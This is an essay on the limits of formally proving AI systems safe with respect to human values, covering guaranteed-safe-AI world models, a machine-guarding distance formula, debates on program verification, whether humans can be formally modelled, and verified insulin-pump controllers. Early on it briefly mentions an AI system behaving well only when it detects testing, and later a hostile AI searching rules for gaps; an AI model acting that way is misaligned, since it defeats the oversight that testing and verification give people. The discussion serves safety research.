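# Limits of formally verifying AI systems against human values and preferences

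## What a formal proof about an AI system establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a specification, which is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Engineers use it on microprocessors, aircraft controllers and the software in medical devices because a proof holds for every input that the model allows, whereas tests check only some inputs.

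Some AI researchers want formal proofs about advanced AI systems because testers can miss rare failures and because a capable system might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. The most ambitious of them, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, hold that even social systems can be modeled precisely enough for proof. An AI system that gives advice, drives a car or designs a drug affects people, so a proof that it respects human values needs a mathematical model of those people as well as of the machine. The model has to cover their bodies and minds, what they want, and how they live together.

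### The three parts of the claim

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a formal safety claim about an AI system into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including people. The specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that produces or checks the proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

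At best, the verifier proves that the system never violates the specification. Otherwise, it may prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or compute an estimate that converges on such a bound as it runs longer. All of these guarantees hold relative to the world model.

The world model is the hardest part to trust, but without it the verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never commands more than a certain speed. It can't check for harm, which depends on what happens in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm depends on many facts about the world in which somebody follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful,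 but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. The paper's other examples also involve modelling people. The world model for a medical diagnosis system is a model of the human body, and the one for a self-driving car contains models of humans with their preferences and objectives.

### A person as a single number

Factory safety offers a case small enough to work through in full. A machine has a dangerous moving part. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams with a sensor, stands some distance in front of it, and the machine stops when somebody breaks the beams. How far away must the curtain stand? The international standard ISO 13855 answers with a formula:

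S = K × T + C

Here S is the distance from the curtain to the danger zone and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the time from when the beam is broken until the machine is safe, which is the sensor's reaction time plus the machine's stopping time. C is the distance a part of the body, usually a hand, can get past the curtain before the sensor reacts.

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2019), an identical adoption of the standard's 2010 edition, sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. For a curtain too coarse to notice a hand, it sets C at 850 millimetres, the standard reach of an arm. If the whole system takes half a second to stop, then

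S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm

This example has all three parts of a verification claim. The specification is that nobody touches the moving part before it stops. In the world model, a person walks towards the machine at a speed v of at most K, with an arm stretched out no further than C, and the machine stops within T. The proof starts when the beam breaks, with the hand at least S − C = 800 millimetres from the danger zone. In the next half second the hand travels v × T, which is at most 800 millimetres, so it cannot reach the danger zone before the machine has stopped.

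If the person runs at, say, 4 metres per second, their outstretched hand covers the 800 millimetres in 0.2 seconds and reaches the machine 0.3 seconds before it stops. Even with both arms at their sides, the runner covers the full 1,650 millimetres in about 0.41 seconds, which is still before the machine stops. Every step of the proof remains valid, but its premise that v is no greater than K is false for this person.

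The standard states that it does not cover running, jumping or falling, and that other kinds of approach can be faster than the speeds it assumes. The values of C come from body measurements between the 5th and 95th percentiles of people aged 14 and over. Children might be quicker, and the sensor might detect them later, so the 2010 edition requires the designer to allow for them. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers only people aged 14 and over and still excludes running. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where DDS is the new name for C and K for walking is still 1,600.

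### Verification and validation

The figure of 1,600 comes from the standard, which describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". That is a good reason to use them, but a different kind of reason from the three steps of algebra. Verification checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, while validation checks that the specification matches what people want and that the world model matches the world. Validation rests on measurement, experience and judgement.

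Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applies the distinction between verification and validation to AI agents. Verification compares an agent's actions with a set of rules. Validation compares the rules with the consequences of following them, which requires reasoning from consequences back to actions through a model of the world. Physics and chemistry are incomplete, and chaos limits prediction even where they apply. An intelligent agent will also deal with people, so the model has to include psychology and sociology, which Jilk considers far less successful than physics. He uses the rule "never kill a human" as an example. A designer who tries to list every weapon, poison and method will never finish, and rewriting the rule as "do not be the cause of a human's death" leaves the whole difficulty in defining "cause".

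A much simpler specification can go wrong in the same way. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors. Its specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct, gives it 14, and gets 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the programmer had forgotten to exclude 1. Even after the programmer excludes 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith then considers a contract with a supplier for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies the temperature range, power consumption, cost and volume, but these terms do not rule out a refrigerator that throws projectiles when the door opens. The contract is also too strict, since a customer who puts a running toaster inside can complain that the temperature is out of range.

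When engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were developing the onboard computer that helped guide the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, simulation could only sample the states that the design might enter. They therefore added a property checker, a tool that explores all of them, and established that the design had no errors for any legal input. The proof was limited to legal inputs in a model of the computer, so it did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer itself, let alone the physical process of landing.

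### The argument that a proof never reaches the world

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith opens with this false alarm and argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented it. A program and its specification, he reasons, are based on the same model of the world. The proof shows that the program meets the specification, but not that the model fits the world, and no theory exists of how models relate to the world. The designers' model left out the moon, so the specification and the proof would have left it out too. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He adds that simulation has the same limitation, because a simulation also runs inside the model.

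Smith thought people were an especially bad case because so little about human behaviour can be specified formally. Designers usually avoid this problem by specifying the system relative to what its operators do, so the specification covers only the machine's internal actions. The designer can then prove that the system raises the voltage on a certain line by three volts, but not that it launches a missile only if the attack is real, which is what everybody wanted to know.

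Three years later the philosopher Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further and argued that the whole project was impossible, because even in theory there could be no completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform. He reasoned that deduction applies to an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is part of a causal system, and knowledge of causal systems is empirical and uncertain.

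The reaction was furious. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, critics complained that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, which did not aim at an absolute guarantee. The logician Barwise replied more carefully in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. He pointed out that all applied mathematics has the same conditional form: the theorem holds of the world if the model fits the world, and usually nobody can prove that the model fits. If Fetzer's objection defeated program verification, it would defeat physical science too. Physicists and engineers trust a model because they built the thing it describes and understand it, or because its predictions keep coming true. Computers do well by this standard. Barwise cites a letter from Bevier and two colleagues, who argued that physical logic gates do not always behave like their mathematical counterparts but that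 the gap is too small to matter.

Barwise has the better argument, at least for circuits and code. But he also distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which includes its users and surroundings. A model of the whole system must cover what the user believes about the program, what she is likely to want, and whether she can use a mouse quickly and accurately. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. His defence of proof therefore depends on how well the model fits, and he thought the fit was worst for people. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson reached a similar view by looking at accidents. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she traces nearly all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, which are a failure of validation.

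Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to a modern version of the objection, which is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

A proof can account for uncertainty in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps. Then the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and about 37 per cent after 1,000. Somebody also has to know ε, and finding it for a model of people is itself a validation problem.

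Their next answer is that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be exploiting regularities in the world. That seems right about prediction, but it does not follow that anyone can read the model or prove theorems about it. The same paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

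Finally, they point out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This repeats Barwise's reply and is the strongest of the three. A regulator can dispute an assumed walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second because somebody wrote it down, but a given person may still walk faster than that.

### What "complete" can mean

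The options differ in how much about human beings would have to be written down. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange them on scales according to how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition and preference |
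| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top, with neural networks tying human concepts to physical states |
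| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

A separate scale for verifiers runs from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read and check). The paper counts only Levels 8 to 10 as strong.

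Different parts of one system can be at different levels. Engineers might hold a sensor to Level 5 but use a much weaker model for the system's interactions with society, where, according to the paper, that rigour is unlikely to be available. The light curtain is at about Level 3 on both scales because experts chose the numbers and the specification protects people from one kind of injury.

The scales help to separate three things that people can mean when they ask for a complete model of humans.

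In one sense, a model is complete if it can predict what a person will do, or what will happen to them, in any situation that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues do not count on having such a model, and they remark that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

Another is a full statement of what people want, which is Level 7 of the specification scale. Perfect prediction would not supply it, because a model could forecast every reaction to a piece of advice without determining which reactions are good. The paper does not require Level 7 for a useful guarantee, and many of its examples need far less.

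The third is over-approximation, in which the model allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Suppose an abstract state a stands for a real state x. Whenever the real system can move from x to x′, the abstract system must be able to move from a to some state that stands for x′. If no path through the abstract system leads to harm, then no real path does either. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model need not be "complete" and suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof must cover.

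The light curtain works this way. Its model covers everybody who approaches at 1.6 metres per second or less, without predicting where they will walk or why. It fails with the runner because the set was too small. The designer can enlarge the set by raising K to 10 metres per second, roughly a sprinter's pace, but the distance then grows from 1.65 metres to 5.85 and the factory needs a bigger floor. If speed has no limit, no distance is enough and the proof fails. Over-approximation therefore needs a bound on what people can do that is tight enough to leave the system useful. The human body limits how fast people can run, but it is much less clear what would bound their reactions to advice, persuasion or the loss of a job.

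Allowing for a larger set of behaviours also doesn't fix a specification that leaves something out. The light curtain's proof would still hold if the machine deafened its operator. To support verification against human values, a complete formal model of humans would have to answer every question about people that a specification of those values could depend on. Some of those are questions of fact, for which a generous bound can sometimes replace an exact answer. Others are about what people want, and a bound on their behaviour can't answer those.

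## Whether a complete formal model of a human being is possible in principle

The argument that a complete formal model of a human being could exist starts from physics. Physicists know the laws that govern the matter in a human body, and a computer can calculate the consequences of those laws to any precision needed. Since a human being consists only of that matter, some computer program would reproduce everything a human being does, and that program would be a complete formal model.

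This conclusion means only that the model would exist in the way that a perfect strategy for chess exists, whether or not anyone can write it down.

### The argument from physics

Carroll (2021) defends the premise about known laws in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Facts about people supervene on facts about particles if no fact about people could differ without some difference in the particles. Carroll argues that everyday life supervenes on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak fields.

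His argument relies on modern quantum field theories each having an energy limit below which they should stay accurate, whatever deeper theory underlies them. Newton's law of gravity came with no such limit, so nobody could tell in advance where it would fail. Physicists have tested the Core Theory in colliders up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, whereas the bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electronvolts. Even if everyday life is defined generously enough to include the nuclear reactions inside the sun, it involves energies of no more than 10⁹ electronvolts.

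Undiscovered particles and forces probably play no significant part in the body. Carroll compares an undiscovered particle with the neutrino. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with one of that person's atoms. A particle that affected thought or digestion would have to interact far more strongly than neutrinos do. In quantum field theory, collisions between ordinary particles can produce any particle that interacts with ordinary matter, so colliders would have revealed such a particle, unless it was so heavy that it must also be extremely rare. Experiments also show that any undiscovered force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and electrical forces would swamp one with a shorter range.

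Carroll presents this as a good reason for belief, not as proof, and he lists ways it could fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produced it and a cantaloupe did not. The apparently random outcomes of quantum measurements might follow some hidden pattern. Or the world might not be entirely physical. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions the starting point. People believe that large things depend on small ones mainly because they see examples in everyday life, such as cloth made of woven threads, and quantum mechanics has taught physicists not to trust everyday intuitions at very small scales. That is a reason for some caution, but it does not identify anything in a human body that the Core Theory gets wrong.

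The premise about computation has had less attention. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) asserts that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system, and lists bounding the errors as an open challenge. The premise is plausible for the matter in a human body, which consists of atomic nuclei and electrons interacting through electromagnetism and gravity. However, an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ numbers to store the full quantum state of n particles with two possible states each. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a human body has more than 10²⁷ atoms. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth but would still have to be enormous. Because quantum theory gives probabilities, the program would also produce a range of possible futures for the person instead of one.

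The program may still exist, but knowing that it exists is little help to someone who wants to use it in a proof.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro want a model that people can use. They write that the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that designers can then define guardrails on what may happen. They rely mainly on provable contracts, which are secure hardware that allows an action only after checking that it complies with formal rules. Higher-level contracts would control how the rules change, and one at the highest level might encode basic human values.

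They support the plan with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property of a system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find that way. The theorem applies once somebody has written the axioms, but it doesn't help with writing axioms about people.

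Omohundro defended the programme in a 2024 online debate, citing Carroll's paper for the claim that the fundamental laws are known. Carroll's paper supports the physical part of the programme but not the social part. "Understanding atoms and particles doesn't help much with understanding psychology or economics," Carroll writes, and he calls it ludicrous to think that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels.

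For those levels Omohundro pointed to engineering. The world's roughly five million bridges rarely fall down, because engineers have equations, tables of material properties and a good idea of where each model stops being valid. Software could encode these rules and prove that a design follows them. A critic answered that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule while looking for gaps in them, and a hostile AI system would do the same. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and took this as a reason for more formal modelling.

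He also answered the objection that no procedure can verify every possible program. Engineers do not need one, he said, because they can design their systems so that proofs about them are feasible. This is a good answer for software and much hardware. But nobody designed human beings that way, and the people around a machine are part of the world in which it has to be safe.

Omohundro's proposal became more modest when critics asked how anybody could prove that a DNA sequence will not harm a human body. He replied that he had a much simpler proof in mind. A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence that lacked a digital signature from a regulator or safety committee, and the proof would cover the signature check and the hardware's resistance to tampering. That seems far more achievable and would be worth having, but it leaves the human body out of the formal model, so the regulator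 or committee would still have to judge whether a sequence is harmful.

### Deriving the freezing of water

Another objection in the debate was that scientists do not derive higher levels of description from lower ones. They use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and choose them with the help of experiments at the higher level. The objector gave the example of someone who knows quantum field theory but has never seen water freeze or read about any experiment on it. This person would have no idea how water freezes under pressure, and would certainly not predict ice VII, one of the crystal forms that water takes at high pressure.

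A defender of Carroll's position granted that nobody could simulate water from the Standard Model in practice, but held that the theory still determines its freezing point. With an unlimited computer and no adjustable numbers, the simulation would give the value that people measure. The defender argued that the weak nuclear force and the gravity between molecules don't affect freezing, and that the strong nuclear force matters only because it holds nuclei together, although calculating an oxygen nucleus directly from its quarks was far beyond the supercomputers of the time. That leaves the electromagnetic behaviour of nuclei and electrons, which is described by one of the most precisely tested theories in science. A new effect that acted on large collections of atoms would very likely have shown up in those tests.

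Evidence from semiconductors suggests that researchers doing calculations "from first principles" don't simply adjust their approximations until the right number comes out. For decades, the standard method underestimated the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current. Researchers in the field knew this and kept reporting the low values.

I would be odd to pick a single winner here, because the two sides were defending different claims.

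The defender claimed that physics determines what water does, while the objector claimed that nobody can derive what water does from the physics. The objector's point matters more for verification, because a formal proof is a derivation that a person or machine has to produce. The defender agreed that formal verification probably does face this limit.

### Measuring a particular person

To reproduce a particular person, a simulation would also need to start from the state of that person's body and brain at some moment. Quantum mechanics rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, and no known instrument can record every molecule of a living brain. Researchers needed years to map the cells in about a millionth of a human brain.

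An approximate starting point might do if small errors stayed small. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ, the largest tolerable error is Δ and errors grow at a rate λ, then the forecast is useful for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Forecast length grows only logarithmically with measurement precision, so even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only slightly. If errors double every second, a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about ten seconds. A human being has no single error growth rate λ. Body temperature is fairly stable from hour to hour, whereas a choice between two equally attractive jobs might depend on almost anything.

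Omohundro's answer was that a proof does not always need a forecast. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point, v its speed and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. Its total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero, so E is constant. Since ½kx² can never exceed E, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, wherever it started. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and at most 2 joules of energy, it stays within 20 centimetres.

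This is over-approximation, as with the light curtain, and it is the best answer to the measurement problem. It depends on finding a quantity, like energy, that limits the behaviour in question. A critic thought it very unlikely that complex cognitive systems have such neat simplifications. Omohundro accepted that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but said that designers can constrain these systems and prove that they stay within the constraints. Designers can do this with an AI system but not with the people who use it.

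### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith (not the Smith who wrote *The Limits of Correctness*) reject the argument from physics because they deny that knowing the laws is enough to build a working model. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), which keeps the core argument of the first, they argue that an AI system that equals human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They reason that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which together form a complex system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that runs on a computer.

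They argue that complex systems have two properties that make statistical models fail. Averaging over time and space loses information about these systems, and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of their history. For instance, a man's reaction to a dog may depend on a bite he received thirty years ago. They argue that an approximate model also fails, because its results deviate exponentially from reality.

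The bite affects the man today only through the traces it left in his brain. A description detailed enough to include those traces would not need his history, but measuring them would still be a problem.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, gives the most thorough reply. He argues that the first edition conflates the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim and compare it to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But they offer no proof of that kind. They survey existing methods, show where each falls short, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that no revolution in mathematics will solve the problem. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not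 have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes such systems as algorithmic.

Smith's statements support Rapaport's case. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of the calculus. If new mathematics could overcome the barriers, they are not logical impossibilities. The book's first edition also called it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network that responds appropriately in any given conversation. In 2023 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

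Rapaport's other reply is that AI does not need a perfect model. A program can produce the same results as a person without going through the same internal steps, and people themselves get by with partial models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this cannot be achieved for complex systems. Rapaport questions whether anybody needs that much, since a car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers would already be an improvement. This is a convincing defence of AI, but formal verification does require that reliability, so Landgrebe and Smith could be wrong about AI and still be largely right about proofs that involve people. An imperfect model of pedestrians may well lead to a safer car, but a theorem about the car holds on the road only if the pedestrians stay within the model's bounds.

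### Davidson on mental and physical descriptions

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict law connects mental descriptions with physical ones. A strict law has no exceptions and no qualifications such as "other things being equal".

Davidson concluded that no exceptionless law could match a belief, such as the belief that it will rain, with a type of brain state, because beliefs and physical states are identified by such different standards. A woman who picks up an umbrella may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be sunny and want shade, or she may be returning the umbrella to a friend. To decide, an observer considers everything else she says and does, and looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of her as a whole. One new remark can change the entire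 interpretation. A physicist measuring a particle's charge does not have to make sense of the particle as a rational agent.

Davidson accepted that mental facts supervene on physical ones, so his view is compatible with Carroll's. A perfect physical simulation of the woman would contain her decision to take the umbrella, but there would be no strict rule for finding that decision among the movements of her atoms.

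Functionalists reply that such a rule is possible if mental terms stand for causal roles. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that usually causes distress and attempts to make it stop. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis described a general method. It combines everything that people commonly accept about mental states into one long statement, T(pain, belief, desire, …), then replaces the mental words with variables to get T(x, y, z, …). Pain is whatever state fills the place of x when the whole statement is true, or nearly true. In principle, a program could search a simulation for states that fill these roles. T could also include Davidson's demand that people make sense as a whole. And as Jerry Fodor argued in 1974, sciences such as psychology and economics do not need strict laws, because they can work with generalisations that have exceptions.

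The functionalist reply is good enough for psychology, but a proof needs more precision, and T is full of words like "usually". If injury usually causes pain, a system that checks for pain will miss the injured person who feels none, so the verifier has to know about that case or bound how often it occurs. Functionalism gives a method for writing the definitions that Davidson thought could never be strict, but those definitions will be as loose as the common beliefs they are built from.

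### The argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no computer program could match a human mind. By this theorem, any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a true statement G that F cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something F cannot. Since this argument applies to every such F, they concluded that no formal system captures what the mathematician can do.

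The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. G is true if F is consistent, and she knows that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a familiar system. But if F were a complete description of her own reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) identify as a core objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

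Their own theorem shows the role of that assumption. Suppose a program A always finishes, and outputs either whether a given program eventually stops or "unknown". Now suppose a program P runs A on P itself. If A outputs that P stops, P runs forever. Otherwise, P stops at once. If A's claims are never false, A cannot output that P stops, and therefore P does stop. A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and know that P stops, which A can never report. Without that trust, the person would not know it. Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that a machine which is both accurate and trusted in this sense must miss some problems that people can solve, not that people can outreason every machine.

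If Lucas and Penrose were right, something in the brain would have to be noncomputable. Penrose looked for it in quantum measurement, which is one of the loopholes on Carroll's list. Even then, the gap in the model would concern mathematical insight, and a specification about injury or consent would seldom depend on whether a person can see that a Gödel statement is true.

### Simulating, predicting and defining

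Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to explain an operation to a patient and ask for her agreement. The hospital wants a proof that the system never leads to an operation without consent.

The argument from physics, Lucas and Penrose's argument, and the doubts about whether large things depend entirely on small ones all concern whether a program could simulate the patient. Landgrebe and Smith also answer no, but they don't give the proof that their answer needs. The evidence favours the view that such a program exists, at least if the Core Theory covers everything in her body and a computation can approximate it closely enough.

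Predicting whether she will sign the form on Tuesday requires a measurement of her present state, a calculation that finishes before Tuesday, and errors that stay small in the meantime. The objection about freezing water bears on this prediction, as does Landgrebe and Smith's point about exponentially growing errors. Simulating one patient would not be enough, because the hospital's proof has to cover everybody who might walk in and, as Rapaport observes, there is no generic brain. Over-approximation could replace exact predictions if the bounds on what patients can do were tight enough.

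Even if the hospital had the simulation and its predictions were perfect, it would still need to define consent in terms of what the simulation contains. Let s be a complete physical state of the patient and her surroundings, and let C(s) equal 1 if she has consented and 0 if she has not. If facts about consent supervene on physical facts, identical states always get the same value, so some function C exists. But knowing that C exists is not enough to write it down. Her signature is easy to find in s, but a signature is not consent if she misunderstood the risks or signed because her brother threatened her. Davidson's argument is relevant to this question of how to define consent, but hardly at all to the other two questions.

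A functionalist might define C by questioning the simulated patient and counting her as having consented if she would say so after a full explanation, with nobody pressing her. This is better than looking for a signature, but somebody must still decide what counts as a full explanation, how much family pressure is too much, and whether to ask her before the operation or after it has gone wrong. The simulation could produce her answer under each of these conditions, but people who disagree about what consent requires would still disagree about which answer should count.

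## Formal models of the human body

Formal models of people work best for the body, and automated insulin delivery is probably the best example. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin every few minutes and sets how much insulin the pump delivers. Too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days, and insulin cannot be removed from the body once the pump has delivered it.

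### Bergman's minimal model

In 1979 the physiologist Richard Bergman and three colleagues published a model of glucose and insulin that is small enough to write in two lines:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)G + p₁Gb + M

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − Ib)

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Glucose in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) | Varies |
| Gb | The person's resting level of glucose | About 120 mg/dL in type 1 diabetes |
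| M | Glucose arriving from a meal, in mg/dL per minute | Zero or more |
| I | Insulin in the blood, in milliunits per litre (mU/L) | Varies |
| Ib | The resting level of insulin | Differs between people |
| X | The strength of insulin's effect on glucose, per minute | Varies |
| p₁ | How fast glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin | 0.028 per minute |
| p₂ | How fast insulin's effect fades | 0.025 per minute |
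| p₃ | How fast extra insulin builds up the effect | 0.000013 per minute² for each mU/L |

In the first equation, glucose drifts back towards Gb, insulin removes some more, and meals add to it. In the second, insulin above the resting level increases the effect X, which then fades. At the typical value of p₂, half of X remains after about 28 minutes, so a controller that detects an overdose can only stop the pump and wait.

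Doctors call blood glucose below 70 mg/dL hypoglycaemia, and severe cases lead to seizures, coma or death. A specification for an insulin pump can therefore require that glucose never fall below 70 mg/dL. Engineers usually add an upper limit, because a pump that never delivered insulin would meet the lower limit and kill its wearer.

With these numbers the lower limit has a short proof. Suppose that G has just fallen to 70. Meals can only raise glucose, so

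dG/dt ≥ −(0.028 + X) × 70 + 0.028 × 120

As long as X is at most 0.02, the right-hand side is zero or more and glucose can't fall any further. X can't rise above 0.02 if p₃(I − Ib) is at most p₂ × 0.02, which means insulin is no more than about 38 mU/L above its resting level. If G starts at 70 or above and X at 0.02 or below, a pump that keeps insulin within this limit satisfies the specification in the model, whatever the person eats.

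That proof covers one set of parameters. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ may each be 30 per cent higher or lower, the worst combination cuts the limit from 38 mU/L to about 14 mU/L. A proof with this lower limit covers many more people, but the pump can then use much less insulin to bring glucose down after dinner.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved a stronger result for a controller that responds to the sensor. They added a third equation for how the pump raises insulin and the body clears it. They showed that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL for every patient whose parameters lie within set bounds and every meal below a set size, provided that six inequalities hold. The proof uses the same reasoning as above, that glucose at either edge of the range must be moving back inwards.

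In 300 simulated three-day runs of the minimal model, with varying patients and meals, glucose never left the range. Singh and colleagues then connected the same controller to a more detailed simulator with 13 variables and gave six virtual patients three meals. Glucose stayed above 70 but was over 180 for 6.6 per cent of the time. That is well within the clinical target of at least 70 per cent of readings in range, but the theorem had guaranteed 100 per cent, and only the model of the patient had changed.

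The theorem also assumes that the controller's estimates of glucose and insulin are never wrong by more than three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about one in 370 exceeds this bound.

### Checking every possible night

Proofs by hand become hard when the model has more variables and the controller switches between settings. Reachability analysis automates them. It starts from a set of states, such as every glucose level between 120 and 160, and computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the equations could reach from there in the next few minutes. It then repeats the step from the new region. If the regions never reach 70, no path through the model does either. To cover a range of patients, the analyst treats p₁, p₂ and p₃ as extra variables that start anywhere in their ranges and never change.

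Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, applied this to a pump that switches between five rates of insulin delivery depending on the sensor reading. They represented the patient with a ten-variable model by Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues at the University of Padova, which tracks glucose and insulin through the blood, liver and other tissues. The patient starts with a glucose level of 120 to 160 mg/dL, eats a meal with 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and sleeps for 12 hours. Each sensor reading may be off by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.

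The pump sets its rate every five minutes, or 144 times a night. When a region straddles a switching point, the program splits it and follows both parts. To keep the number of parts manageable, it later merges parts from the same moment into one larger region.

With the first set of delivery rates, the analysis proved in 264 seconds that glucose never falls below 70. It could not exclude levels above 300, although no simulation reached them. This may be a false alarm, because the analysis overestimates the range of possible glucose levels. A second set of rates passed both tests in 223 seconds. Neither set passed the third test, which required glucose to be between 70 and 180 during the last two hours of the night.

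This is a real proof about a fairly realistic model, and it took less than five minutes. However, Chen and colleagues varied only the meal, the starting level and the sensor error, and used one fixed set of patient parameters. An earlier verification they mention, of a controller for use during surgery, covered ranges of patient parameters but left out meals and sensor noise. They also replaced the equations for digestion with simpler curves that fit closely, without proving that the curves enclose the originals. They reasonably defend this on the grounds that the original equations were themselves only a fit to error-prone laboratory measurements.

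### A simulator in place of animals

Dalla Man's model is also the core of a simulator jointly developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients, a third of them children and a third adolescents, each with their own values for the model's 26 free parameters. The simulator also includes simulated sensors and pumps. In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. Three months later, the agency allowed a human trial with simulations as the only supporting evidence.

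A simulator can also test things that nobody would try on a person. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated a pump that jammed at its maximum rate and emptied all 300 units of its insulin. Blood glucose fell from 110 to 70 mg/dL in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, but took over two hours to fall that far in one with low sensitivity.

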